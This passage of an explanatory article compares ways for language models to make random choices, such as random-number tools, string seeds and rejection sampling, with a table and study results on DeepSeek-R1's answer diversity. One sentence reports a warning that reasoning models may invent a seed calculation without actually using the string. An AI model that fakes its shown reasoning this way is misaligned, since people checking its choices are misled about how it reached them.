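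A model trained this way could still fail if it chooses an answer during its reasoning. Developers would also need to check that the training doesn't make it vary its answers to questions with only one correct answer. Gu and colleagues note that other researchers have trained networks of the same general type to behave randomly, but they think this may be difficult with current large models.

### Choosing a method

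The methods differ in what they cost, what can make separate calls depend on one another, and how easily someone can check them.

| Method | Extra work per choice | What can link separate calls | How to check a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number tool | One tool call | A generator that restarts | Compare the logged number with the odds |
| Code written by the model | Writing and running code | A fixed or shared seed | Inspect the code and the seed |
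| Number in the prompt | A short calculation | Reused numbers | Repeat the calculation |
| Algorithm worked through in reasoning | Long arithmetic | Reused seeds | Run the algorithm on a computer |
| String seed | One string and a calculation | Repeated strings | Repeat the calculation, if the model shows it |
| Dual seeds | Two strings and several calculations | Repeated pairs of strings | Repeat each step |
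| Rejection sampling | Up to two calls on average | Reused proposals | Measure acceptance rates over many calls |

A string seed can be checked only if the model writes out its calculation. Misaki and Akiba warn that reasoning models may otherwise invent a calculation without using the string. Even a correct calculation shows only that the answer follows from the string, not that the string was random.

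Guo and colleagues object that a model still can't randomise by itself if it relies on an outside generator. This limitation matters for research into what models can do, and in systems that don't allow tools. But people can't produce fair coin flips in their heads either, so they usually use a coin. When the odds are known, a program can make the draw and give the model the result. When the odds aren't known, the model can state the whole distribution, which it does far better than sampling from it, and a program can then make the draw.

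Open-ended requests are harder to hand over to a tool because there is no list of options to draw from. Misaki and Akiba gave DeepSeek-R1 100 requests, such as naming a horse or telling a short story, and collected eight answers to each. On average, 4.7 of the eight were clearly different when the prompt just asked for variety, 5.7 when the model had a random number tool, 6.0 when the prompt included a random string, and 6.2 when the model wrote its own string. The tool did worse than the strings partly because the model often called it incorrectly. In the stories and poems, the model tended to use different parts of its string to choose different details, which is harder to do with a single random number.
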